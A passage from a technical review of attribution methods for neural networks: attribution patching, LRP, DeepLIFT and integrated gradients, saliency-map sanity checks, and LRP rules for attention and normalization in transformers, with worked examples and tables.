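Suppose z is −1 on the base prompt and 2 on the second prompt. The output rises from −0.16 to 1.95, a change of 2.11. Attribution patching estimates this change by multiplying the difference in z, which is 3, by the derivative at −1. The curve slopes downward there, with a derivative of −0.083, so the estimate is −0.25, which has the wrong sign.

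The LRP slope is GELU(z)/z = Φ(z), or 0.159 at z = −1. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use this slope in relevance patching, where they call it the "identity rule" and treat Φ(z) as a constant during the backward pass. Multiplying the slope by the change in z, which is 3, gives an estimate of 0.48. This has the right sign but is less than a quarter of the true change in output, 2.11. DeepLIFT divides that true change by 3, so its slope of 0.704 reproduces the change exactly.

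| Change in z | Exact change in output | Gradient | Slope from zero (LRP) | Slope between the two points (DeepLIFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | 2.11 | −0.25 | 0.48 | 2.11 |
| 2 to −1 | −2.11 | −3.26 | −2.93 | −2.11 |
| −1 to −0.9 | −0.007 | −0.008 | 0.016 | −0.007 |

LRP's slope from zero is more accurate than the gradient for both large patches. For the small patch, the gradient is nearly right and LRP has the wrong sign. LRP is exact when the second activation is zero. Neither method uses the second prompt to determine the slope, so neither can be right for all patches.

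### The second prompt as a reference

DeepLIFT's main practical difficulty with images is choosing the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues recommended asking what one wants to measure differences against, and said that a good choice depends on knowledge of the field. They used a blank background for digits, and for DNA they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence.

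In activation patching, the second prompt provides the reference input that DeepLIFT needs. A researcher would need to store the value entering each activation function in both runs and use the function's slope between those two values in the backward pass. This requires no extra forward passes, because attribution patching already runs the model on both prompts.

But the result would not be exact for a whole model, because activation patching changes one component at a time. DeepLIFT takes its slopes from a full switch between prompts, in which every neuron moves to its value on the second prompt. After a single patch, a later neuron usually moves only part of the way to that value.

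Suppose the GELU neuron above receives its input from two components, A and B, which contribute 0.5 and 2.5 of the total change of 3. Patching A alone moves z from −1 to −0.5 and changes the output by 0.004. DeepLIFT's estimate is far too high, at 0.5 × 0.704 = 0.35, and the gradient's estimate of −0.04 is closer. Patching B alone changes the output by 1.56. DeepLIFT estimates 1.76, whereas the gradient gives −0.21. DeepLIFT's error is the better kind for a filter, because overestimating an unimportant component is less harmful than underestimating an important one.

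Ancona and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on real networks. They zeroed random sets of n features and correlated the change in output with the sum of the features' scores. With n = 1, this is the image counterpart of patching a single component. On one digit classifier with tanh neurons, gradient-times-input approximated the single-feature effects better than the other backward methods. For effects involving many features at once, they recommended integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an effect.

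They also proved that no method of the kinds they studied can give correct sums for feature sets of every size unless the model behaves linearly, because one score per feature can't describe the interactions between features. The same limit applies when a researcher uses a patching estimate both to measure single effects and to choose a circuit.

Relevance patching does not use DeepLIFT's slopes, despite the good fit. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite DeepLIFT as related work but compute their multiplier from the base prompt alone. Later work on interacting components tested DeepLIFT on language models.

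### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. This violates an axiom they called implementation invariance. Ordinary gradients satisfy it because the chain rule gives the same overall derivative whatever the intermediate steps are.

Finite slopes don't obey the chain rule in general. They do in a chain where each step has one input, since the intermediate differences cancel. The trouble begins when neurons combine several inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues compared these two networks, which always have the same output:

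f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1) with reference (0, 0), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In f, the value entering the last ReLU rises from −1 to 1, so the Rescale slope there is 0.5 and the scores are (1.5, −0.5). In g, that value rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1 and the scores are (2, −1). Sundararajan and colleagues argued that training could produce either version for reasons unrelated to the function, and that explanations should not change as a result.

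They reported that LRP also gives different scores for f and g, but this depends on the rule. LRP-0 gives (3, −1) for both because it equals gradient-times-input in a ReLU network. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, LRP is invariant only for standard rules on certain architectures, and specially designed rules can break the invariance.

The positive-only (z⁺) rule can assign most of the relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. Consider y = x₁ + 99 ReLU(x₃) − 99 ReLU(x₃), where separate neurons compute the last two terms. These terms cancel, so y = x₁. But at x₁ = x₃ = 1, the z⁺ rule counts only the positive contributions, 1 from x₁ and 99 from x₃, so it gives x₃ 99% of the relevance. The γ-rule with γ = 0.25 still gives x₃ 95%. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports the same failure in VGG19, an image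 classifier, modified so that each output depended on only one region of the picture. Adding two neurons to a layer left the outputs unchanged but moved nearly all the z⁺ relevance to regions with no connection to the output.

The axiom needs some adjustment for patching, which is meant to study a model's implementation. Two models can compute the same function with different attention heads, and those heads need not have the same effects. But the exact effect of patching a component depends only on the function from that component to the output, so rewriting the later layers without changing that function leaves the effect unchanged. If an estimate changes after such a rewrite, it must be wrong for at least one of the two versions.

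A method can satisfy the axiom and still be inaccurate. For f and g, setting x₁ alone to 0 lowers the output by 1 and setting x₂ alone to 0 raises it by 1, so the exact scores are (1, −1). Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks and gradient-times-input gives (3, −1), so each method makes the same error on both. Rescale is also wrong for both networks, but by different amounts.

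## Randomization tests and what they showed about propagation rules, 2018 to 2023

Implementation invariance requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examined whether saliency methods produce different maps for networks that compute very different functions, as a method that explains the networks should.

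Adebayo and colleagues were concerned that researchers had been choosing saliency methods by how convincing the pictures looked. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, also produces convincing pictures because it traces the outlines of objects. But it doesn't use a network, so its output can't explain how one works. The group found that some saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output for the same photographs.

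### The two tests

The parameter test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and computes the map again. The cascading version randomizes the output layer first, then works back toward the input until the whole network is random. The layer-by-layer version randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others.

The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them until the network gets more than 95% of the training set right. This network can only have memorized the labels, and on new images it does no better than guessing. If its saliency maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the saliency method can't be used to learn how images relate to their labels.

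Adebayo and colleagues took Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and randomized it in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They compared maps by the rank correlation of the pixels, both with the signs of the scores and with absolute values. For the photographs they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures, and a correlation of edge directions. All of these measures were close to zero between gradient maps and random noise, so a high value means that two maps are alike.

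### Passes, failures and mixed results

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the features in the last convolutional layer and produces a coarse map. Guided backpropagation, which is an ordinary backward pass except that it sets negative gradient values to zero at every ReLU, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps from both guided methods did not change however much of the network they randomized. In one example, the guided maps of a hand X-ray were virtually the same for a trained network and a completely random one.

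That result was somewhat exaggerated. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the original code kept the guided maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own runs, the guided backpropagation maps still didn't change when the last layer was randomized, so the method still failed, but at the later layers.

Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. A bird was still recognisable in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues traced the remaining similarity to the multiplication by the image. When they multiplied one image by two unrelated random vectors, its outline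 remained visible in both products.

An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied with a note defending integrated gradients, which passes the cascading test if one compares signed scores. Their objection also applies to patching, where the sign shows whether a component helps or hurts the right answer. Patching scores also include the patch difference, a factor analogous to the image. If a researcher randomizes only the later layers, the patch differences of earlier components stay the same, so a ranking by absolute score can look stable even when the multipliers applied to those differences are meaningless.

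Edges can also appear in a saliency map when the gradient isn't multiplied by the image. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform area, the pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows in the map whatever the filter's weights are.

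### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the network's input in a random network with one layer of many convolutional filters, regardless of the class being explained.

The proof works by averaging many random filters. A filter is active on an image patch only if its weights point less than 90 degrees away from the patch, so the average of many active filters is a scaled copy of the patch. In the ordinary gradient, the random weights of the next layer give about half of these filters a negative sign, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative half, and the remaining filters add up to a scaled copy of the patch.

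The average of a moderate number of filters is accurate if the filters are small. When Nie and colleagues replaced the convolution with a fully connected layer, 70,000 neurons gave a worse copy of the input image than 64 filters did.

Training only partly changes how guided backpropagation behaves. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so guided backpropagation recovers the parts of the image that contain them. In VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and three dense layers, Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomized the dense ones, and the guided map hardly changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map considerably but left the guided map almost the same.

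### The rank-one argument

Sixt and colleagues traced a similar failure in some LRP rules to a different cause, the product of the layers' matrices. An LRP rule for one layer amounts to a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the fraction of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i in the layer below. Under the positive-only (z⁺) rule, no entry is negative and each column adds up to 1.

In this invented example, every layer of a network has two neurons and the same matrix, with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). Class A starts with a relevance of 1 in the first neuron, and class B with 1 in the second. The table shows the relevance of the two neurons after one, two and four layers. The last two columns repeat the calculation with −0.4 in place of 0.4, because an ordinary gradient can have negative weights.

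| Layers | A, positive only | B, positive only | A, one negative entry | B, one negative entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | (0.70, 0.30) | (−0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.37, 0.39) | (−0.52, 0.24) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | (−0.07, 0.24) | (−0.32, −0.15) |

With only positive entries, each layer shrinks the gap between the classes to 0.3 of its previous size. After four layers the two maps are practically the same, and after ten the gap would be about 0.000006. With one negative entry, the two maps still point in quite different directions after four layers.

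The columns of a product of positive matrices are positive mixtures of the first matrix's columns, so they always lie between them, and each further layer narrows the range. In the limit all the columns point the same way. A matrix like that has rank one and can be written as C = cγᵀ, with c the common direction and γ a list of scale factors. For any vector v that arrives from the later layers,

Cv = (γ · v) c.

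The pattern of the map is therefore always c, and the later layers determine only its size and sign. Researchers usually rescale saliency maps before displaying them, which hides the size. The maps still look sensible because the direction c depends on the image and on the weights of the early layers.

Sixt and colleagues proved the limit for sequences of non-negative matrices that converge to a fixed matrix, unless that matrix has a column of zeros or two perpendicular columns. Dense layers meet these conditions. Convolutions converge more slowly across the whole image because each filter connects only neighbouring positions.

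This would be a serious defect in a patching estimate. For the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", the backward pass starts with 1 for one name and −1 for the other. In the positive-only example, the difference between the two names' scores at the first neuron would be 0.3 after one layer but 0.008 after four. The scores would cancel almost completely, even for components with a large exact effect on the logit difference.

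### Which rules converge

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in real networks by replacing the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors, passing both down through the network and computing the cosine similarity between the results. A similarity of 1 means the later layers no longer influence the pattern. They tested a six-layer network, VGG-16, and ResNet-50, which is a deeper classifier with skip connections.

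They describe the αβ-rule by subtracting the negative shares, so that α − β = 1.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | does not converge |
| z⁺ rule (α = 1, β = 0) | converges, among the fastest |
| αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1 | converges |
| αβ-rule with α = 5, β = 4 | converges, but less strongly on VGG-16 |
| LRP-0 in dense layers, αβ-rule in convolutional layers | converges once the αβ-rule takes over |
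| DeepLIFT | does not converge |
| DeepLIFT with positive and negative parts kept apart | converges |

LRP-0 avoids this convergence because it equals gradient-times-input in these networks. The settings with β above zero still converge, so having a few negative entries isn't enough to prevent it. Raising α and β further did prevent convergence, but the maps became noisy. With the z⁺ rule, the median similarity was already above 0.999999 in the six-layer network.

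The mixed strategy, which uses LRP-0 in the dense layers and the αβ-rule below them, works less well than it appears to. On VGG-16, randomizing the network mostly makes whole regions of the map brighter or darker, while the detail within each region stays the same. On ResNet-50, even these regional changes largely disappear.

Sixt and colleagues did not report on the ε-rule or the γ-rule. The ε-rule keeps the signs of LRP-0 and should behave much like it when ε is small. The γ-rule approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows, so a large γ is likely to cause the same problem, though these experiments do not show at what value it would begin.

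The version of DeepLIFT that separates positive from negative contributions avoids convergence because negative weights in the linear layers turn positive relevance into negative relevance and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, each kind of relevance had its own chain of matrices, and both chains converged.

Their test of class sensitivity, which compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one, divided the methods in the same way. SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In a picture containing both a cat and a dog, the z⁺ rule produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The researchers suggested that few people had noticed this problem because the standard image sets label only one object per picture.

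A common repair is to subtract the other classes' maps from the chosen class's map. This removes what the maps share, but Sixt and colleagues found that it does not fix the underlying convergence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) criticises existing theories of such behaviour for describing known failures without predicting new ones. It argues that these maps represent the input information the network used, rather than a score for each input.

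### Dependence on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accepted that an explanation should depend on the model but doubted that the randomization experiments had tested this fairly. When an image contains only a digit, a random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and the correct map for a trained network also highlights the digit. Similar maps from the two networks are therefore not evidence against the saliency method.

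They designed tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. They also put two ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label.

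Guided backpropagation passed the modified test. Its maps differed clearly from those of the random network, and in the tasks with several objects they highlighted the one that mattered. The plain gradient also passed, so the test did not favor either method. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test, when carried out carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

Their result doesn't contradict the rank-one argument or the theory of image recovery. Training on a new task can change the early layers, and under both, those layers can affect the map. The espresso experiment compares a fine-tuned network with others that had not learned the task. A stricter test would keep one trained network and change only the class being explained, as Sixt and colleagues and Nie and colleagues did.

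The general warning from randomization tests is still useful. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, interprets a failed check as applying to one combination of method, network and task, and not necessarily to others. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to object detectors and singled out EfficientDet-D0 as a detector whose explanations pass.

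### Criticism of randomizing from the top

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Five of the six authors had helped introduce LRP in 2015 and so had an interest in the outcome, but other researchers can check their arguments.

They used each method's map to choose the 30 most important regions of a photograph, replaced those regions with a blurred copy and recorded how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than those three in the cascading test.

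One reason is that SSIM rewards noise. It contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that drew random pictures would therefore appear extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, as Balduzzi and colleagues had found, so part of their good score may come from that.

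The other reason is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, so an accurate map gives the grass a score near zero both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. If two groups of neurons are the same size and one has activations at least ten times those of the other, the weaker group has about a 3% chance or less of contributing more, according to the formula in Binder and colleagues.

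Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals, because most of the signal went around that layer. The LRP map barely changed either, as it should if it explains the model accurately. The same caution applies to randomizing a single layer of a language model, because the residual stream also carries signal around it.

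Binder and colleagues therefore recommended using the test only to decide whether randomization has any effect on a map, not to rank the methods that pass. They admitted that blurring regions also has problems, since the result depends on how one alters the picture. Blurring also has the weakness that Yona and Greenfeld pointed out. When a photograph has one main object, any map that outlines it will indicate good regions to blur, even if the map would be the same for every class. A method can therefore do well on blurring and still have the class insensitivity that Sixt and colleagues measured.

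With activation patching, a researcher can measure how much a map ought to change by running exact patches on both the trained and the randomized model. If the exact effects hardly differ, the estimates should hardly differ either. If the exact effects differ a great deal, an estimate that stays the same is wrong for at least one of the models.

### Sensitivity to weights and accuracy

Passing the parameter test shows that a method's scores depend on the weights, and passing the label test shows that they depend on what the network learned from its labels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) treats the check as a necessary condition. It is far from sufficient, because doubling every score or reversing every sign would not change the result.

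Passing a randomization test also doesn't mean that the scores correctly predict what an intervention would do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes reading attributions as causal answers among the standard errors, separately from failed sanity checks. The multiplier in attribution patching is an ordinary gradient, the kind of score that passed both tests, but the method's estimate for a large patch had the wrong sign in the earlier GELU example.

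Randomization tests are more useful for rejecting a method than for validating one, and they don't require exact activation patching. Researchers later built randomized controls for language-model circuits.

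## Propagation rules for attention and normalization, 2020 to 2025

Bach and colleagues designed LRP for classifiers built mainly from weighted sums and activation functions. Transformers also contain layer normalization, which divides a vector by a measure of its own size, and attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Gradient-times-input, which equals the simplest LRP rule in ReLU networks, no longer adds up to the output when it passes through either operation. The new rules for transformers mostly work by treating some number as a constant in the backward pass.

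### Normalization and Euler's theorem

Software for layer normalization adds a small constant ε to the variance so that it never divides by a standard deviation of zero. Without ε, doubling the input also doubles the standard deviation, so the result stays the same. If f(x) is the model's output as a function of the vector x entering the normalization, then f(cx) = f(x) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

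Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0.

If rescaling a function's input doesn't change its output, Euler's theorem implies that its gradient-times-input scores sum to zero, however large the output is.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that when ε is included, the fraction of the relevance that gets through the normalization is ε / (Var(x) + ε), or about one millionth when the variance is 1 and ε is one millionth. The paper also compares the sum of the scores with the output in two trained transformers. In the one that classified digits, the sum and the output were almost anticorrelated.

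The gradient isn't wrong here, because rescaling the whole vector really has no effect. But it can be a poor guide to what happens when one input disappears. Take a simplified normalization that divides by the vector's length, y = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²), at the point (3, 4), where y = 0.6:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Length held constant at 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
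| Drop in y when that input alone is set to 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The second row shows the remedy Ali and colleagues proposed. It gives the exact effect of x₁ but misses the effect of x₂, which changes y only through the vector's length. The gradient is nearly right for x₂ and too low for x₁. If x₁ were a small part of the vector, the two methods would give it almost the same score, so the choice between them matters most for large components.

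### The detach operation

PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, has a function called detach. It returns its input unchanged, but the backward pass treats the result as a constant. The rule for layer normalization therefore takes one small change to the code:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) / detach(√(Var(x) + ε)),

where x̄ is the mean. The model's outputs stay the same, and only the gradient changes. Multiplying this modified gradient by the input gives the LRP scores.

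Written as relevance, the rule is

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [xᵢ(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / (xⱼ − x̄)] × R(yⱼ),

where N is the number of entries and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The Llama models use RMSNorm, a version of normalization that doesn't subtract the mean. There the rule is simply R(xᵢ) = R(yᵢ).

The result of these rules is still a gradient, so it can be multiplied by a patch difference instead of an input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later used such rules this way in relevance patching.

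### Attention weights as constants

In attention, gradient-times-input counts some of the output more than once. For a product ab, it gives each factor a score of ab, so the scores add up to 2ab.

In an invented attention head, one position attends to two tokens whose values are 3 and −1. The query is 1 and the keys are 2 and 0, so the match scores are 2 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 2.52. Gradient-times-input assigns 2.64 to the first value and −0.12 to the second, which add up to the output. It also assigns 0.84 to the query and 0.84 to the first key, which brings the total attribution to 4.20.

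Ali and colleagues derived the size of this excess. At each position, it comes from the covariance between the match scores and the vectors that the head averages, counted once for the keys and once for the queries. This covariance is unlikely to be zero, because the model computes the scores from the same vectors.

Their solution is to hold the attention weights constant. With pᵢⱼ for the weight that position j puts on token i,

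yⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢ × detach(pᵢⱼ).

The head is now a weighted sum, so the usual LRP rule for linear layers applies:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) × R(yⱼ).

All the relevance goes to the values, and the queries and keys get none. Researchers had already treated gates in recurrent networks this way.

To compare the rules, Ali and colleagues started with a blank sentence, restored its words from most to least relevant, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. Most of the improvement came from the normalization rule. On SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, gradient-times-input scored 0.847. The attention rule alone raised this to 0.855, the normalization rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908. On the longer IMDB reviews, the attention rule alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911. The attention rule helped more in a second test on SST-2, which removed the least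 relevant words first. Adding it to the normalization rule cut the error from 1.78 to 1.56.

### Activation functions and gates

An activation function has one input, so that input receives all of the output's relevance. This is the identity rule, R(z) = R(g(z)), and its detach version is

g(z) = z × detach(g(z)/z).

The constant for GELU is Φ(z), the slope from zero in the earlier example. SiLU, another common activation function, is z × σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid, so its constant is σ(z). Both functions are zero at z = 0, so the code can set the output to a constant zero there to avoid dividing by zero.

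Many newer models, including Llama, have a gated MLP, which multiplies the output of an activation function by a second weighted sum of the same inputs. The half rule gives each factor half of the product's relevance, R(a) = R(b) = R(ab)/2. As code it is

ab = ½ab + detach(½ab).

The half rule is correct when both factors fall to zero. If a = b = 1 and both fall to 0, the product falls by 1. Gradient-times-input predicts a fall of 2, and the half rule predicts 1. But if both factors fall only to 0.9, the product falls by 0.19, while the gradient predicts 0.2 and the half rule 0.1. When only one factor falls to zero, the gradient is exact and the half rule predicts half the actual fall. A patch can produce any of these changes, depending on the two prompts and on which factors the patched component feeds into.

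### AttnLRP

Holding the attention weights constant leaves out everything that determines where a head looks. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore propagated relevance through the attention weights as well. They applied the half rule to both products in attention. For the output O = AV, with A the attention weights and V the values, the weights receive

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ) × R(Oⱼₚ),

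apart from a tiny stabilizing constant in the denominator. The values receive the same terms summed over j instead of p. The product of queries and keys works in the same way.

Between the two products is the softmax, where their rule is

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ × (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ)),

with x the match scores and s the resulting weights. This does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues argued that it shouldn't, because a softmax over N zeros still produces weights of 1/N, as if it had a bias. They reported that most earlier attempts to force conservation at this step could make the scores numerically unstable.

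*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves that the softmax rule is gradient-times-input, so it needs no detach. The paper also proves that the detach versions of the other rules are correct. Its implementation of AttnLRP ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software, which computes relevance explicitly at each layer.

| Operation | Rule | Code for the backward pass |
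|---|---|---|
| Normalization | hold the scale constant | (x − x̄) / detach(scale) |
| Attention, Ali and colleagues | all relevance to the values | detach(A) × V |
| GELU or SiLU | identity rule | z × detach(g(z)/z) |
| Gate | half rule | ½ab + detach(½ab) |
| Attention products, AttnLRP | half rule | ½AV + detach(½AV), same for queries and keys |
| Softmax, AttnLRP | ordinary gradient | softmax(x) |

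For the invented attention head, the scores are:

| Method | First value | Second value | Query | First key | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 2.64 | −0.12 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 4.20 |
| Attention weights constant | 2.64 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 | 2.52 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.68 |
| Drop in output when that item alone is set to 0 | 2.64 | −0.12 | 1.52 | 1.52 | |

The plain gradient is at least as close as the other two methods in every column, although its sum is furthest from the output. This illustrates that conserving relevance and predicting single effects are different aims, but one small head is not enough to determine which method works best in a deep network.

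Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on the language models Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5 and on several vision transformers. They removed inputs in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves. In 2024 they reported that AttnLRP outperformed existing alternatives by a large margin, including methods that perturb the input. The result covers the models and methods of the time and predates comparisons with GIM, a modified backward pass for interacting components. It also reflects how well each method orders many inputs for removal, not how accurately it estimates the size of any single effect.

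### A test with subject-verb agreement

*A Close Look* compared the two ways of handling attention on about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences. In each sentence, the model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, with at least one distracting noun between the subject and the verb. As in the patching experiments, the researchers explained a difference between two logits. They scored each method by the average of 1/rank for the verb's subject, so a method that always ranked the subject first would score 1.

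| Model | Attention weights constant | AttnLRP | Gradient-times-input | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The first three methods ranked in the same order on a larger model from each family. On GPT-2, gradient-times-input was no better than random scores, while both LRP variants were far better. But neither variant was best in every case, and the researchers could not explain why the model families differed. ALTI-Logit was the best method on GPT-2. It isn't a form of LRP, but it also treats the attention weights as constants.

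The right answer in this test comes from grammar, so an accurate explanation would lose points if the model chose the correct verb partly because of other words. Comparing the explanation with the measured effect of removing each word avoids this problem.

### The leave-one-out comparison

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares LRP with leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time and records the change in the output. Leave-one-out is the closest counterpart of activation patching for input tokens. The paper proves that AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance, because its scores depend on the order of multiplication.

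Their proof uses y = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where y = 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the half rule gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which splits into 6 and 6. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets 12 and the others get 6 each:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half rule, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| One equal split among three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 |
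| Gradient-times-input | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

If the software treated the product as a single step, Achtibat et al.'s general rule for N factors would give each input a score of 8. The scores would no longer depend on order, but they would still be a third of the leave-one-out effects. You et al. suggested a similar remedy for transformers: propagating relevance through a larger part of the attention block in one step.

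You et al. also built two small digit classifiers with attention but no softmax. Both had the same weights and computed the same function, but one multiplied (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. Their correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, as its axioms require, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this reordering, and You et al. claimed only that ordinary attention may have a similar problem.

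Their second experiment used BERT-base models trained to classify the sentiment of SST sentences and IMDB reviews. They masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. They compared AttnLRP with the variant that holds attention weights constant, which they called CP-LRP. On SST, the average correlation with these leave-one-out changes was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On IMDB, it was 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.26 for CP-LRP. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both datasets.

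To find where the difference arose, You and colleagues held the attention weights constant in only some of the 12 layers and used AttnLRP in the rest:

| Layers with constant attention weights | Correlation on SST | Correlation on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| none (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| first 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| first 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| last 6 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| last 3 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| all 12 (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

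You et al. concluded that constant weights help most in the middle and later layers. The SST results clearly support this, but on IMDB the differences are small, and using constant weights in only the last three layers reduced agreement.

Much of AttnLRP's error has been attributed to its softmax rule. One reason given is that the rule uses the softmax's slope at the current attention scores, which can be a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed completely. This is plausible, but comparing AttnLRP with CP-LRP doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax rule. Switching to CP-LRP also removes the half rule, so either change could account for the improvement.

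In the same experiments, tests that removed many tokens in order of relevance sometimes ranked the methods differently. On SST, AttnLRP scored 0.83 and CP-LRP 0.79, while ranking tokens by their exact leave-one-out effects scored only 0.78. On IMDB, where the test removed blocks of 16 tokens, the exact effects scored 3.14 and both LRP variants scored more than 6. The exact effects of single removals are therefore not always the best guide to removing tokens in groups, for the same reason that perfect fidelity doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit.

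### Internal components

All of these comparisons rank input tokens, or parts of an image or a molecule. The backward pass also produces scores for heads and neurons, and a few researchers have used them. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped the backward pass at a chosen layer to score that layer's attention heads. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find influential neurons, such as one in the small language model Phi-1.5 that responds to ice and cold places. By switching neurons off and on, they changed an output from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store". This shows that these neurons affect the output, but not that a neuron's score predicts the size of its effect.

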